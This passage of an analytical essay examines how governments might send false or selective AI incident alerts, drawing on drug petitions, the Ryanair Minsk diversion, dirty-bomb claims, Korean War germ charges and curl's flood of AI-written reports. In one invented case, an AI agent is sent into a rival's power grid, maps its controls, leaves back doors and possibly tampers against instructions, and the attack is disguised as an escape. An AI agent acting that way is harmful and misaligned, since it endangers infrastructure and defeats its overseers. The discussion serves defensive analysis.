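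With selective disclosure, every statement in the alert is true. For example, a laboratory might test a rival's public model twenty times, find that it passes nineteen runs and fails one, and report only the failure. Suppose a model with a serious flaw would fail 30% of runs, a sound one would fail 5%, and the recipient initially thought there was a 10% chance of a serious flaw.

| What the recipient knows | Probability of a serious flaw |
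|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One failure, which it takes to be the only run | 40% |
| One failure, from a reporter that would have reported any failure in twenty runs | 15% |
| One failure and nineteen passes | 0.2% |

A single failed run is six times as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, so a trusting recipient who hears of one becomes much more worried. But a sound model has a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty runs, so a reporter that picks out failures will usually have one to send even when nothing is seriously wrong. If exactly one run in twenty failed, the full record would be strong evidence that the model is sound, because that result has a probability of 38% for a sound model and 0.7% for a flawed one.

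Checking the alert doesn't help much here, because the log is authentic and the failure happened. The recipient needs to know how many runs there were. If there were a hundred, a sound model would have a 99% chance of failing at least once, and the reported failure would be almost useless as evidence. In formal models of disclosure, a recipient who knows what evidence the reporter holds can draw conclusions from what is missing, but a rival seldom knows what the reporter holds.

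The failure would still matter if the report included the full record. If customers run the model 10,000 times a day, a 5% failure rate means 500 failures a day, and a few of them might do real damage. The selective report misleads readers about how often the model fails, but not about how bad a failure would be.

### Safety petitions against generic drugs

The best-measured parallel comes from American drug regulation. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act, for example by withholding approval of a generic drug until its maker does more tests. According to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017), the process dates from the 1970s and was meant for ordinary citizens, and delaying a generic by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

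Brand-name companies filed 92% of the petitions aimed at pending generics between 2011 and 2015. The FDA denied 92% of these petitions, and 98% of those that arrived within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right, as Carrier reports in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018). According to the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the agency denied 71% of the 265 petitions resolved in fiscal years 2008 to 2023, granted 4% and granted 22% in part, and companies withdrew the rest. Much of the difference in denial rates probably comes from how each source counts partial grants, some of which concern only labelling or procedure.

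Delay is harder to measure than denial. Carrier notes that the FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but the agency doesn't count a delay if it answers the petition by the legal deadline, even if it would have approved the generic sooner without the petition. It has also denied petitions on the same day that it approved the generics they opposed. In those cases, the petition may have held up the approval, or the FDA may have already decided on its answer and waited to release it. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* describes a study of 158 petitions filed between 2000 and 2012, 60 of them in the year before the FDA approved the generic. The researchers think this suggests a motive of delay.

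Congress tried to stop the practice in 2007 with section 505(q) of the federal drug law. It bars the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the agency finds a delay necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must certify that they did not delay filing, and the FDA must answer within 150 days, down from the original 180. The FDA may also dismiss a petition quickly, but only if the petition's primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face. The FDA had never used this power when Carrier wrote, and called the conditions "extremely difficult to meet". Officials cannot tell a company's purpose from a document about drug safety, and an argument that eventually fails may look plausible at first.

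Filings rose after the reform but have since fallen. The FDA received four such petitions in fiscal 2023, and none delayed an approval. The agency thinks guidance it issued in 2019 may have helped. Under that guidance, it examines petitions more sceptically and intends to refer those meant mainly to cause delay to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. However, because the law sets a deadline for these petitions, the FDA must put them ahead of other work, including other petitions that raise safety concerns. A company that files a weak warning can therefore slow the agency's response to a good one.

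### The case against Shire ViroPharma

In February 2017 the FTC brought its first case that treated citizen petitions as a breach of competition law, against Shire ViroPharma. The company sold Vancocin capsules, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. The drug was no longer under patent, and its American sales had grown from about $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million in 2011. In 2006 the FDA told Akorn, a generic manufacturer, that laboratory tests of how a copy dissolved could show that it was equivalent. ViroPharma wanted the agency to require trials in patients instead.

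According to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief*, ViroPharma made 43 submissions to the FDA and filed three lawsuits over six years, but never supplied clinical data to support its position. One consultant's plan listed petitions and lawsuits among the tactics to use before generic approvals to "slow them down". Other consultants told the company in 2008 that its petition was the only thing holding up final approval of a generic. In August 2009 a panel of sixteen independent experts voted unanimously against ViroPharma's position, and the company then made 23 more submissions. An FDA employee told Akorn in July 2010 that its application was ready but that the agency had to resolve the petitions first. The FDA approved the application 21 months later, on the day it rejected ViroPharma's scientific arguments.

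ViroPharma had forecast that competition would halve its Vancocin revenue within a year. At 2011 sales, a month of delay was therefore worth roughly $12 million to the company, far more than a petition is likely to cost.

In 2009 ViroPharma told the FDA that "initial data" from a study supported its argument, but according to the FTC it never submitted the data or disclosed that it had later abandoned the study. ViroPharma also argued that the disease changes a patient's gut in ways that could affect how a generic capsule works. The FDA replied that this would affect the company's own drug, Vancocin, just as much. One of the company's consultants called that reply "annoyingly true" and wrote that they had no answer "except doubt and uncertainty". The recipient of an AI alert could use the same test. If the hazard is as general as the reporter says, it should affect the reporter's own models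 too, and the recipient can ask what the reporter has done about it.

All of this remains an allegation, because no court ruled on the substance. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission's Wings* (2019) explains that the appeal court upheld the dismissal because the FTC may bring such a suit only when a company "is violating or is about to violate" the law, and ViroPharma's petitioning had ended years before. FDAnews' *Shire Division Asks Court to Dismiss FTC Suit over Citizen Petitions* reports that Shire called the FTC's total an "exaggerated counting exercise" because it counted some documents twice, once as a petition and once as a public comment. The FTC also chose which of the company's internal messages to quote.

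### No FDA between states

We know that most drug petitions fail because the FDA rules on each one. It has the generic maker's data, can call in outside experts, and must give an answer. Washington and Beijing have no one to judge AI incident alerts in this way.

False alerts are weaker when no regulator can hold up the recipient's work. Akorn could not sell its capsules until the FDA acted, however poor ViroPharma's arguments were, whereas a government that receives a doubtful alert can carry on working. However, nobody will rule afterwards on whether the alert was sound. Each side would keep its own count of the other's false alerts, and the two counts would probably disagree.

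The parallel is closer for two laboratories in the same country. If one tells a regulator that the other's new model is unsafe, the regulator may delay the release while it investigates, which gives a false alert more force. The regulator may also have the power to inspect the model, which would make a false alert easier to expose.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

The suspicion that AI companies use safety warnings to slow competitors is already part of American politics. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that on 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's own interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible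 for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he was responding to an essay shared by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California bill Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He answered the objection that state laws could hand China the lead by saying that the real danger was selling China American chips. He also complained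 that anyone could cherry-pick a model's outputs to make it look politically slanted, which is the twenty-run problem from the accused party's side.

Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, a capture strategy needs a rule that hurts competitors more than the company behind it. SB 53 spared the small companies that Sacks said Anthropic was harming, so it is poor evidence for his charge. It did bind Anthropic's large competitors, and a company that already published the safety protocols the bill required would spend less to comply than one that had none. But publishing a document costs a large company little, so the advantage would be small. Amodei's point about customers is less convincing, because a company can sell to thousands of startups and still want to hold back the few that compete with it.

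The argument about China returned in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google said they supported a coordinated slowdown of the industry (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). Trump answered the next day that "negative forces" were raising dangers that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). When the United States proposed the incident channel a week later, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) noted that Trump had resisted calls to slow down, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

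Trump has argued publicly that a pause benefits whoever keeps working. This is true of a one-sided pause, because every month in which American laboratories stop and Chinese ones continue shortens the American lead. The argument does not apply in the same way to a pause that both countries observe, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. But it will affect how each government reads the other's alerts. If Washington advises Beijing to halt a training run, Chinese officials can quote the American argument back, and American officials will be equally suspicious of such advice from China.

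### Why a motive does not make a warning false

A competitor would gain if its rival paused, whether or not the hazard was real. This motive is a reason to expect more false alerts, but it does not show that a particular alert is false.

Rivalry can also produce more true alerts, because competitors look hard for each other's faults. In the earlier example, a serious hazard arises in 200 of 10,000 months. A rival that searches constantly might report 180 of those hazards and send 490 false alerts. A disinterested observer with less reason to search might report 60 and send 98 false alerts. The observer's alerts are more likely to be true (38% against 27%). But a recipient who listened only to the observer would miss 140 real hazards, while one who also checked the rival's alerts would miss at most 20.

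People who dismiss warnings have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI may profit from light regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026, after leaving his post as czar, he helped persuade Trump not to sign an executive order on AI that was under consideration after the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, both developing competing models, made similar calls to the president. Four months later Musk backed the coordinated slowdown. His two positions may be consistent, since a slowdown among companies differs from a government order, but it would be hard to predict both from his commercial interest alone.

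The FDA has faced this problem for years with petitions against generic drugs. Nearly all come from companies with an obvious motive for delay, yet by 2023 the agency had granted ten in full and 58 in part. Carrier, who wants the FDA to reject abusive petitions faster, accepts that the agency has good reason to hesitate, because wrongly dismissing a petition could lead to "safety mishaps years down the road".

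## False alerts as pretext, cover or harassment

A sender can have reasons for a false alert other than delaying someone's research. It may want the recipient to do one particular thing within minutes, or want a story on record before it acts itself. It may also want to excuse an attack it has already made, start a quarrel between two other countries, or wear the recipient out. No state is publicly known to have deliberately sent another state a false AI alert. But governments have raised such alarms about bombs, radioactive material and germs, and investigators and historians have studied several of them closely.

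### Forcing an immediate act

On 23 May 2021, an air traffic controller in Minsk told the pilots of Ryanair flight 4978, flying from Athens to Vilnius, that there was a bomb on board. There was no bomb, but the pilots landed in Minsk, where the authorities arrested two passengers, the opposition journalist Raman Pratasevich and his companion Sofia Sapega. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, investigated the diversion, and its report, *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022), reconstructs it almost minute by minute.

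At 09:30 UTC the controller told the pilots that "special services" knew of a bomb that could go off over Vilnius. Less than a minute later he recommended landing in Minsk. The pilots asked where the message had come from, who was recommending Minsk, and how serious the threat was. Ryanair's operations centre is supposed to grade threats by colour, but nobody answered when the pilots tried to reach the airline on the frequency of its ground agent in Vilnius, so they asked the controller for the colour instead. A man sitting beside the controller, whom the controller took for an officer of the KGB, the Belarusian security service, said, "Let's make it red." Two minutes after hearing "red", the pilots declared an emergency and turned towards Minsk.

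Belarus also sent up a fighter jet, but it took off 17 minutes after the pilots had decided to land, was 55 km away when they did, and was never known to the crew. The alert alone had made the plane land, and it let Belarus detain two wanted people without openly using force. The plane left for Vilnius more than seven hours later, without five of its passengers.

Belarus said Minsk airport received an emailed threat at 09:25 and passed it on by telephone. Records from the Swiss email provider show only one message to Minsk, sent at 09:56, 26 minutes after the controller warned the pilots. Belarus showed the investigators a screenshot of an earlier copy but did not hand over the original file or the server logs, which it said its systems had erased. The man in the control room also spoke of "a mass mailing to all airports" before any other airport had read the email, as far as ICAO could establish.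 Staff in Vilnius found it the next morning, and staff in Sofia two days later.

Even so, ICAO's first report, in January 2022, named no culprit, according to RFE/RL. Investigators were then able to interview the controller, who had not returned to work after his summer leave. He had secretly recorded the control room on his phone. He said he had heard about the bomb at about 07:10, before the plane left Athens. In July ICAO (2022) announced its council's conclusion that senior Belarusian officials had ordered the false warning. Russia's representative objected.

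Establishing this took 14 months, a foreign company's records and an inside witness, but the pilots had only 16 minutes. Most of all, they lacked someone to ask who was not under the sender's control. ICAO concluded that a conversation with the operations centre would have affected the course of events. An electricity company that gets an alert telling it to disconnect its control systems within ten minutes would be in much the same position. It could at least ask whether another step would meet the danger equally well, just as pilots who believe they have a bomb on board need to land, but not necessarily where the sender suggests.

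### Preparing a pretext

A sender may also raise an alarm before doing something itself, so that people already have an explanation when the event occurs. Western governments suspected this in October 2022, when the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British and French counterparts and alleged that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb (an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material) on its own territory. In a joint statement published by the UK government (2022), the three countries' foreign ministers called the allegation "transparently false" and warned against any attempt to use it as a pretext. According to The Jerusalem Post, some Ukrainian and Western officials accused Moscow of seeking cover to set off a dirty bomb itself and blame Kyiv.

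A pretext can work even if the minister who takes the call doesn't believe it. If a device had gone off, governments that knew little about the matter would have remembered that Russia had predicted it, and Ukraine would have had to defend itself against the accusation while dealing with the damage. The Western ministers reduced Russia's advantage by making the calls public and rejecting the claim the same day.

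Russia had also named particular sites, which made part of its claim testable. Ukraine asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to visit. IAEA (2022) reported in November that its inspectors had been given unfettered access to three locations that Russia had named and had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials, though laboratories had yet to analyse the environmental samples. These findings could not rule out a bomb elsewhere, but they removed the specific evidence Russia had offered.

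Vladimir Putin had called for the IAEA to inspect Ukraine's nuclear sites "as fast as possible", as TRT World's *No 'undeclared nuclear activities', dirty bomb evidence in Ukraine* notes. This is weak evidence that he believed the dirty bomb claim, because Russia risked very little by demanding inspections. A Ukrainian refusal would have looked like guilt, and Russia could dismiss a clean result. When inspectors found no trace of a dirty bomb, Russia said that Ukraine had erased the evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *IAEA inspectors find no trace of Ukrainian 'dirty bomb'*.

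No dirty bomb went off in the weeks that followed. Exposure may have stopped a Russian plan, or there may never have been one, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which. In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused France and Britain of considering transferring nuclear weapons to Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026) likens this accusation to the 2022 allegation.

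Suppose a government planning a cyberattack on its neighbour's grid first told other countries that the neighbour's main laboratory had lost control of a model. The neighbour would find it much harder to clear itself than Ukraine did. Work with nuclear material leaves traces that environmental samples can pick up long afterwards, so claiming that the evidence was erased is a weak reply to a clean inspection. But a laboratory can delete a model and its logs in minutes, so the same claim would be hard to refute.

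### Passing off an attack as an accident

In this invented case, country A has deliberately sent an AI agent into the network of country B's largest electricity company. After nine days, B's engineers notice odd logins. A then sends an alert: "A research agent has escaped from one of our laboratories and may have reached your networks. We are trying to stop it."

If B believes this, it will probably not retaliate, and A has time to finish or withdraw. A can also ask for B's network logs "to help find the agent", which would show A what B had detected. B loses time and possibly evidence. If the excuse works, A is likely to use it again.

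| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests intent | Why doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the alert | It comes before B has noticed anything | It comes only once B is investigating | A may have discovered the escape late, and a planner can send an early alert |
| Spread | The agent also entered networks in A and in neutral countries | It entered only networks that matter to B | An attacker can allow some damage at home |
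| Conduct | It took computing power or went on with an ordinary task | It mapped the grid's controls and left hidden ways back in | An agent trained on hacking exercises might do this without orders |
| Preparation | It got in by trial and error | It arrived with stolen passwords | It may have stolen them itself along the way |
| Contact with A | None after the escape | Regular messages to and from A's servers | The messages may be attempts to shut it down |
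| A's records | The agent's task and the laboratory's alarms fit the story | Logs are missing or their times conflict | A holds the records and can edit them |

The attacker controls much of this evidence. Suppose B initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, then learns that the agent has also damaged networks inside A. Suppose too that B would see such damage in 80% of accidents and 20% of careless attacks. If all attackers were careless, the probability of an attack would fall from 50% to 20%. But if half of them deliberately caused some damage at home, so that B would see it in 70% of that half's attacks, the probability would fall only to 36%.

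A's claim that the agent escaped may also be partly true. A might have sent the agent to spy on the company, and the agent might then have begun tampering with the grid against its instructions. Officials in A who knew only about the tampering could repeat the claim in good faith.

B could learn more by asking for information that an attacker would want to withhold, such as a full list of the passwords, flaws and back doors that the agent used. After a real accident, A should want B to close all of them, whereas an attacker would want to keep a few. If B later finds a back door that was not on the list, it has reason to suspect A, but not proof, because A may not know everything its agent did. If the agent passed through a cloud company's servers in a third country, records there could also help, as the Swiss email records did in the Minsk case.

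### Setting third parties against each other

Sometimes the main audience for a false alert is in third countries. On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister alleged in a statement to the United Nations that American aircraft were dropping insects infected with plague and cholera. China backed the charge two days later, and soon claimed that 448 American aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over its north-east within a week. Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, reports that the subject filled a quarter of Soviet media coverage for a month that spring. Millions of people marched in protest in the Soviet bloc and in nearly every Western European capital.

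According to the historian Kathryn Weathersby in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, Stalin thought a long war in Korea would drain American resources and strain relations among the Western allies, and the charges offered him a further propaganda gain. She thinks he misjudged those relations, and that Soviet conduct in the war did more to unite the allies than to divide them.

The charges were easier to believe because Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had given the Japanese officers responsible immunity in exchange for their data. Similarly, a false claim that a laboratory had lost control of a model would be easier to believe if the laboratory had lost control of one before.

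China and North Korea turned down inspections by the World Health Organization and the Red Cross and received delegations they had chosen themselves. The British biochemist Joseph Needham led one of these delegations. When a journalist asked him what proof he had that his samples of plague bacteria came from where his hosts said, he answered "None" and explained that he had taken the Chinese scientists' word for it.

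In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published extracts from twelve Soviet documents, which Weathersby translated. Eleven of the documents date from the months after Stalin's death. In three of them, Soviet officials who had served in North Korea describe helping to create false infection sites to show the delegations. One official adds that they set off explosions near the visitors' lodgings to frighten them into leaving. In May 1953 the Soviet government decided to tell Mao Zedong that the accusations had been fictitious.

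Weathersby thinks the affair began as an honest mistake. Soviet advisers had warned Chinese commanders to expect germ weapons, and when disease broke out, the commanders blamed the American planes overhead. She believes Beijing made the accusation before its laboratory tests were complete and kept it up after Mao learned that the reports were wrong. If she is right, the alert became deliberately false when Beijing did not withdraw it.

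Endicott and Hagerman (1998), in *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, reject much of this. They point out that the documents are copies without archive references, and that Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, had collected the testimony to ruin a rival. They argue that even if the documents are genuine, two faked sites do not show that every site was faked. They add that Chinese archives record plague in 13 places in February and March 1952, and they deny that Mao accepted that the reports were false. An essay in CounterPunch (2021) defends the charges by citing American intercepts of Chinese and North Korean military messages about germ attacks.

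Their point about the two sites is logically sound, but the rest of the evidence favours fabrication. Chinese troops had marched to Korea through Manchuria, where plague was endemic, so outbreaks could have occurred without an American attack. The intercepts are evidence that units believed they were under attack, which we would also expect if Weathersby's account is right. Leitenberg has since published two further documents that he says authenticate the twelve. He also draws on the memoir of Wu Zhili, who ran the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea and called the affair a "false alarm". Wu's testimony is independent of Beria. China and North Korea still maintain the charge.

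### Forged alerts

An outsider that wants two rivals to quarrel can pose as one of them. Digital signatures make this difficult unless the outsider has stolen the secret key or taken over the computer of the official who uses it. The channel agreed in September is also more vulnerable to this until both sides know who may send an alert and in what form, because officials have no set procedure to check an alert against.

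It may be easier to plant false evidence and let a genuine sender pass it on. The email in the Minsk case came from a free, encrypted account opened nine days earlier and was signed "Hamas soldiers". It demanded a ceasefire in Gaza that, according to media reports, had already begun. The sender addressed the same text to six airports, so anyone who heard about it from two of them could have mistaken this for independent confirmation. ICAO accepted that if Minsk had really received the email at 09:25, diverting the plane there could have been defensible. An outsider's false threat might therefore have led honest controllers to divert the plane.

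A criminal group could plant traces in an American laboratory's network that pointed to a Chinese model. The laboratory would report them, and Washington would sign and send the alert. If Beijing called to check, Washington would confirm that it had sent the alert. A call can expose an impostor, but the two sides could detect planted evidence only by comparing the raw logs. A government's denial that it sent an alert doesn't settle the matter either, because a government that regrets a real alert can claim that somebody forged it.

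### Flooding and probing

A sender can also do harm with individually worthless alerts, because the recipient has to spend time on each one. The clearest figures come from curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected flaw to its small security team. From 2019 the project paid a total of more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

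Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports curl received described real vulnerabilities, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg. That rate fell below 5% as people submitted AI-written reports (Stenberg, *The pressure* and earlier posts). In one sixteen-hour period in January 2026 the team received seven reports, bringing the total for the year to 20. None described a vulnerability, though a few identified ordinary bugs, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Well-written but baseless reports took the longest to dismiss. Stenberg read the relevant code three times over one such report before asking the reporter where the supposed flaw was.

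These reporters apparently wanted money rather than to harm curl, but they affected the team the way a hostile sender would want to. LWN reported that Stenberg first asked for a declaration of any AI use with each report, but after the first few, reporters no longer owned up to it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little, and at the end of January he abolished the rewards.

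Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April junk submissions had stopped being a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. Removing the payment probably helped, since submissions dropped sharply right afterwards. But the AI tools were improving in the same months, so removing the payment may not explain the whole change.

The improvement brought a different kind of overload. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day by May, and many deserved attention. In June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, even in an emergency, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) wrote afterwards in *What the bliss taught us* that no emergency had arisen, although he could not yet tell whether attackers had used the gap. In *Daniel's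 week*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of which described a real flaw of low severity.

A government could hardly close an incident channel for a month. Suppose it can check ten alerts a week, and a rival sends forty false ones in a week when there is also one real one. If it cannot tell them apart beforehand and picks ten at random, it has a 24% chance of checking the real one. The rival could also time the false alerts to hide its own attack. A sudden rise in volume, repeated wording and a low rate of confirmation would all be signs of a flood of false alerts, but curl's experience shows that volume alone is not a reliable sign, because true reports can arrive just as fast. Curl made an exception for paying customers, and a government could similarly keep a separate queue for alerts that come with evidence it can test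 quickly.

A rival can probe the recipient with a single false alert. After reporting a flaw in a particular control system, it can watch which networks go offline, how soon, and which agency calls back. It then knows where that software runs, who makes the decisions, and how little evidence they need before acting. A single probe looks exactly like an honest mistake, but a series of alerts that differ in only one detail, such as the name of the software, is more suspicious.

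The recipient can reveal less by acknowledging every alert in the same words after the same interval, and by doing its first checks where the sender cannot see them. But these precautions can delay an urgent response when the alert is true. If an intruder is in the grid, the operator may have to disconnect at once, even though the sender can see it.

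## What repeated alerts do to a reporter's reputation

A reporter that expects to send more alerts has a reason to be honest that the one-shot model of cheap talk leaves out. If the recipient catches it lying, the recipient may ignore its next alert, even if that one is true. Whether this keeps the reporter honest depends on how much it would gain by lying and how likely the recipient is to find out.

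### When honesty pays

Let V be the value to the reporter, in each period, of being believed. Let d be the chance that the recipient discovers a lie, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the reporter gives to the next period compared with this one. A reporter whose lie comes out loses V in every later period. Those losses add up to δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which equals δV/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays as long as:

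one-time gain from lying ≤ d × δV/(1 − δ)

With V = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9 if the recipient always discovers lies and 2.7 if it discovers 30% of them. A lie worth five periods of trust would therefore be profitable only in the second case.

The formula assumes that a lie is exposed immediately or never, and that the recipient never forgives it. The limit is lower if the recipient eventually forgives the lie or if exposure is delayed. It is also lower if the contest may end soon, because the reporter then has less time to be hurt by losing the recipient's trust.

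| Change to the example | Limit if d = 1 | Limit if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.7 |
| The recipient forgives after four periods | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Discovery takes fourteen periods longer | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Each period brings a 30% chance that the contest ends | 1.7 | 0.5 |

If each period is a month, the lie in the third row takes about as long to expose as the Minsk bomb warning did.

The condition also assumes that the recipient already believes the reporter. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) describes an agent with a bad name that rationally does nothing to improve it, because others are too unlikely to notice. The same agent would work hard to keep a good name if it had one. Washington and Beijing could fall into this trap if officials on each side filed the other's alerts without checking them, because nobody would then learn which alerts had been true.

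A different problem arises if both sides know which alert will be the last. The reporter would have nothing to lose by lying in it, so the recipient would ignore it. The reporter would then have no trust to protect in the alert before that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier alert. Selten described this puzzle in 1978 using the example of a chain store that fights off local competitors. Later economists resolved it by letting the competitors suspect, even slightly, that the store enjoys fighting. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) adds that outside news about the store's true character weakens its incentive to build a reputation, because the news erodes that reputation. If the recipient's spies learn whether particular alerts were true, d rises and the reporter gains more from honesty, but if they learn what the reporter is like in general, a good record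 is worth less to the reporter.

### Small truths and one large lie

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a recipient who is unsure of a reporter's motives and can judge them only by the reporter's conduct. A reporter becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. If an issue eventually arises on which a successful lie is worth more than the credibility it would use up, the enemy will lie.

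The honesty condition gives the same result. With a limit of 2.7, a hostile reporter will not lie about a minor software flaw to gain 0.5, but it will lie to gain 5 by halting a rival's training run, and its record may be spotless until then.

A record of accurate alerts is weaker evidence that a reporter is friendly if a hostile reporter would also usually tell the truth. Suppose a recipient thinks a reporter is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, then receives ten small alerts that all prove true. If a hostile reporter would tell the truth about each small matter 80% of the time, the probability that the reporter is hostile falls to 10%. At 95%, it falls only to 37%. If a hostile reporter would always tell the truth about small matters, the probability stays at 50%, however long the record gets.

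Even honest reporters make mistakes, so a false alert doesn't prove that a reporter is dishonest. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to reporters with imperfect information and found that a manipulator can mislead people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Suppose one in five of an honest reporter's alerts proves false, compared with three in five of a manipulator's, and the recipient starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the reporter is a manipulator. One false alert raises that probability to 43%, but two true alerts afterwards lower it to 16%, below the initial 20%.

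Concern for reputation can also suppress true alerts. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an honest adviser whose listener suspects a bias towards one recommendation. When the model is applied to alerts, a hazard is present half the time, the adviser's information is right with a fixed probability, and a biased adviser always prefers a stronger response. In the last round, a biased adviser always warns and an honest one reports what its information indicates. Suppose that information is right 90% of the time. If the listener thinks the adviser is 80% likely to be honest, a warning raises the listener's estimate of the probability of a hazard from 50% to 77%. If the listener thinks honesty is only 20% likely, the estimate rises to just 54%. An honest adviser therefore wants a good reputation, if only so that its later warnings will be believed.

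When an adviser reports over several rounds and its first-round messages carry any information, warning in that round damages its reputation for honesty even if the warning proves correct, because biased advisers warn more often than honest ones. If the honest adviser cares enough about later rounds, its first-round messages convey no information. An American laboratory that finds a real danger in a training method might keep quiet for this reason. A self-interested competitor would also advise others to stop training, so the laboratory may prefer to save its credibility for a more serious danger.

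### Whether states have reputations

The political scientist Anne Sartori uses similar reasoning to explain honest diplomacy in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). A state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed in its next disputes. States therefore often do better to concede issues they would not fight over, so that their word stays credible for issues they care about more. Until such an issue arises, they behave just as Sobel's enemy does.

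Scholars disagree about whether governments keep track of each other in this way. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. If that holds for honesty, a rival's lies will count against it, but its true alerts will seem forced by circumstances.

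*Revisiting Reputation* (2015) argues that studies of decisions made during crises miss the disputes that a good reputation prevented. Its statistical tests closely link a country's past conduct to whether others start new disputes with it, and the link holds even when the leader changes. Survey experiments by Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, published in 2018, suggest that both countries and leaders have reputations. In one experiment, which described a conflict between the United States and China, the country's reputation had a large effect and the leader's had a moderate effect, which was larger when the leader had more influence over the decision.

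A state's reputation may also depend on how stable its willingness to fight is. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, finds that past conduct stops influencing challengers when that willingness is very likely to change between disputes. A modest chance of change makes past conduct more influential, because a state that may be weaker later has a reason to build a reputation now.

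This evidence favours the view that states have reputations, but nearly all of it concerns resolve, the willingness to fight. A government known for resolve could still be thought dishonest. If a reputation for honesty belonged mainly to the leader, a new president every four years would put the reporter in the second row of the table, where the limit is 3.1 or 0.9 instead of 9 or 2.7.

### What false alarms do to people

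Weather forecasters have no motive to lie, so tornado warnings show the effect of false alarms without suspected manipulation. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of the southeastern United States, reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false. In the earlier example, a similar share of alerts was false for the reporter with a 5% false-alert rate.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different proportions of false warnings. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more in areas where that proportion was one standard deviation higher. The study did not observe how people responded to warnings, so the explanation that false alarms led them to disbelieve later warnings is an inference.

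*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect directly. The 354 participants read an overnight temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt a town's roads, then chose between paying for salt and risking a large penalty if the roads froze. The experimenters varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers found a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. However, slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, and a very low rate also led to poor decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decision quality.

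*Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys with 4,162 respondents in all, found little sign of complacency about tornado warnings. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not correlate with their county's actual record. That record also did not predict whether they would take shelter.

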